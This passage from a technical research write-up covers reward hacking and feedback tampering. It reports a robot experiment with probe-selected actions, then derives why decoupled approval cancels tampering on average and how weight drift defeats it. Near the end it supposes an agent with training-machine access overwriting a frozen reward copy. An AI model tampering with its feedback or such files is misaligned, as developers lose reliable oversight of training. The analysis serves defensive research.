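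The researchers then sampled several short sequences of actions at a time and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score. These sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when the sequences were chosen at random or by random features. The unmodified policy had succeeded in all four. No optimizer was involved, so the failure did not come from drift that a frozen copy could have prevented.

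Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate. Random selection did just as badly, so interrupting the policy's usual way of choosing actions may have caused some of the harm. Still, the study contrasts with the factual-error work, in which using a probe to select the best of many interventions increased success. In that work, Prasad and colleagues fitted their reward probes to labels for the result they wanted, a successful correction or retraction, and checked that the predicted probabilities were accurate. A feature that only tends to accompany success gives much less protection, whether or not the network is frozen.

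### Whether decoupled approval helps

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a remedy for agents whose actions can corrupt their own feedback. At each step the policy independently samples two actions, a and b. The agent carries out a, but the supervisor rates b, and training reinforces b according to that rating. Suppose action a tampers with the feedback and adds c(a) to whatever rating the supervisor gives. Its average effect on the update is

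E[c(a) · ∇log π_θ(b)] = E[c(a)] · E[∇log π_θ(b)] = 0.

The first step holds because the policy samples a and b independently, and the second because the derivatives of the probabilities sum to zero. An agent that hacks the rating system therefore raises the rating of an unrelated action, so on average training does not reinforce the hacking. The argument fails if the added amount depends on b. For example, training would still reinforce an action that made the supervisor approve only of further tampering.

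Decoupled approval gives little protection against an optimizer, because readout drift comes from the weights, not from the action the agent took. Drift that raises every score equally already cancels in the behaviour term, but drift that raises only the wrong year's score depends on which answer is being scored, so it violates the condition that decoupled approval needs.

In the original one-weight example, the developers could show the user one sampled output and score another. This would not change the average update, and training would still stall with A at 60 per cent. With the full gradient, the readout term would also remain, since it raises the score of whichever answer the developers score.

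To decouple the optimizer from the reward, developers have to separate the weights that write the answers from the weights that score them. A frozen copy does this, as does a separately trained second network if the two networks don't drift in the same direction. Freezing can also be combined with decoupled approval. An agent with access to the training machine could overwrite the file containing the frozen copy, but decoupled approval would remove some of the benefit of doing so, as long as the altered readout raised all scores equally.
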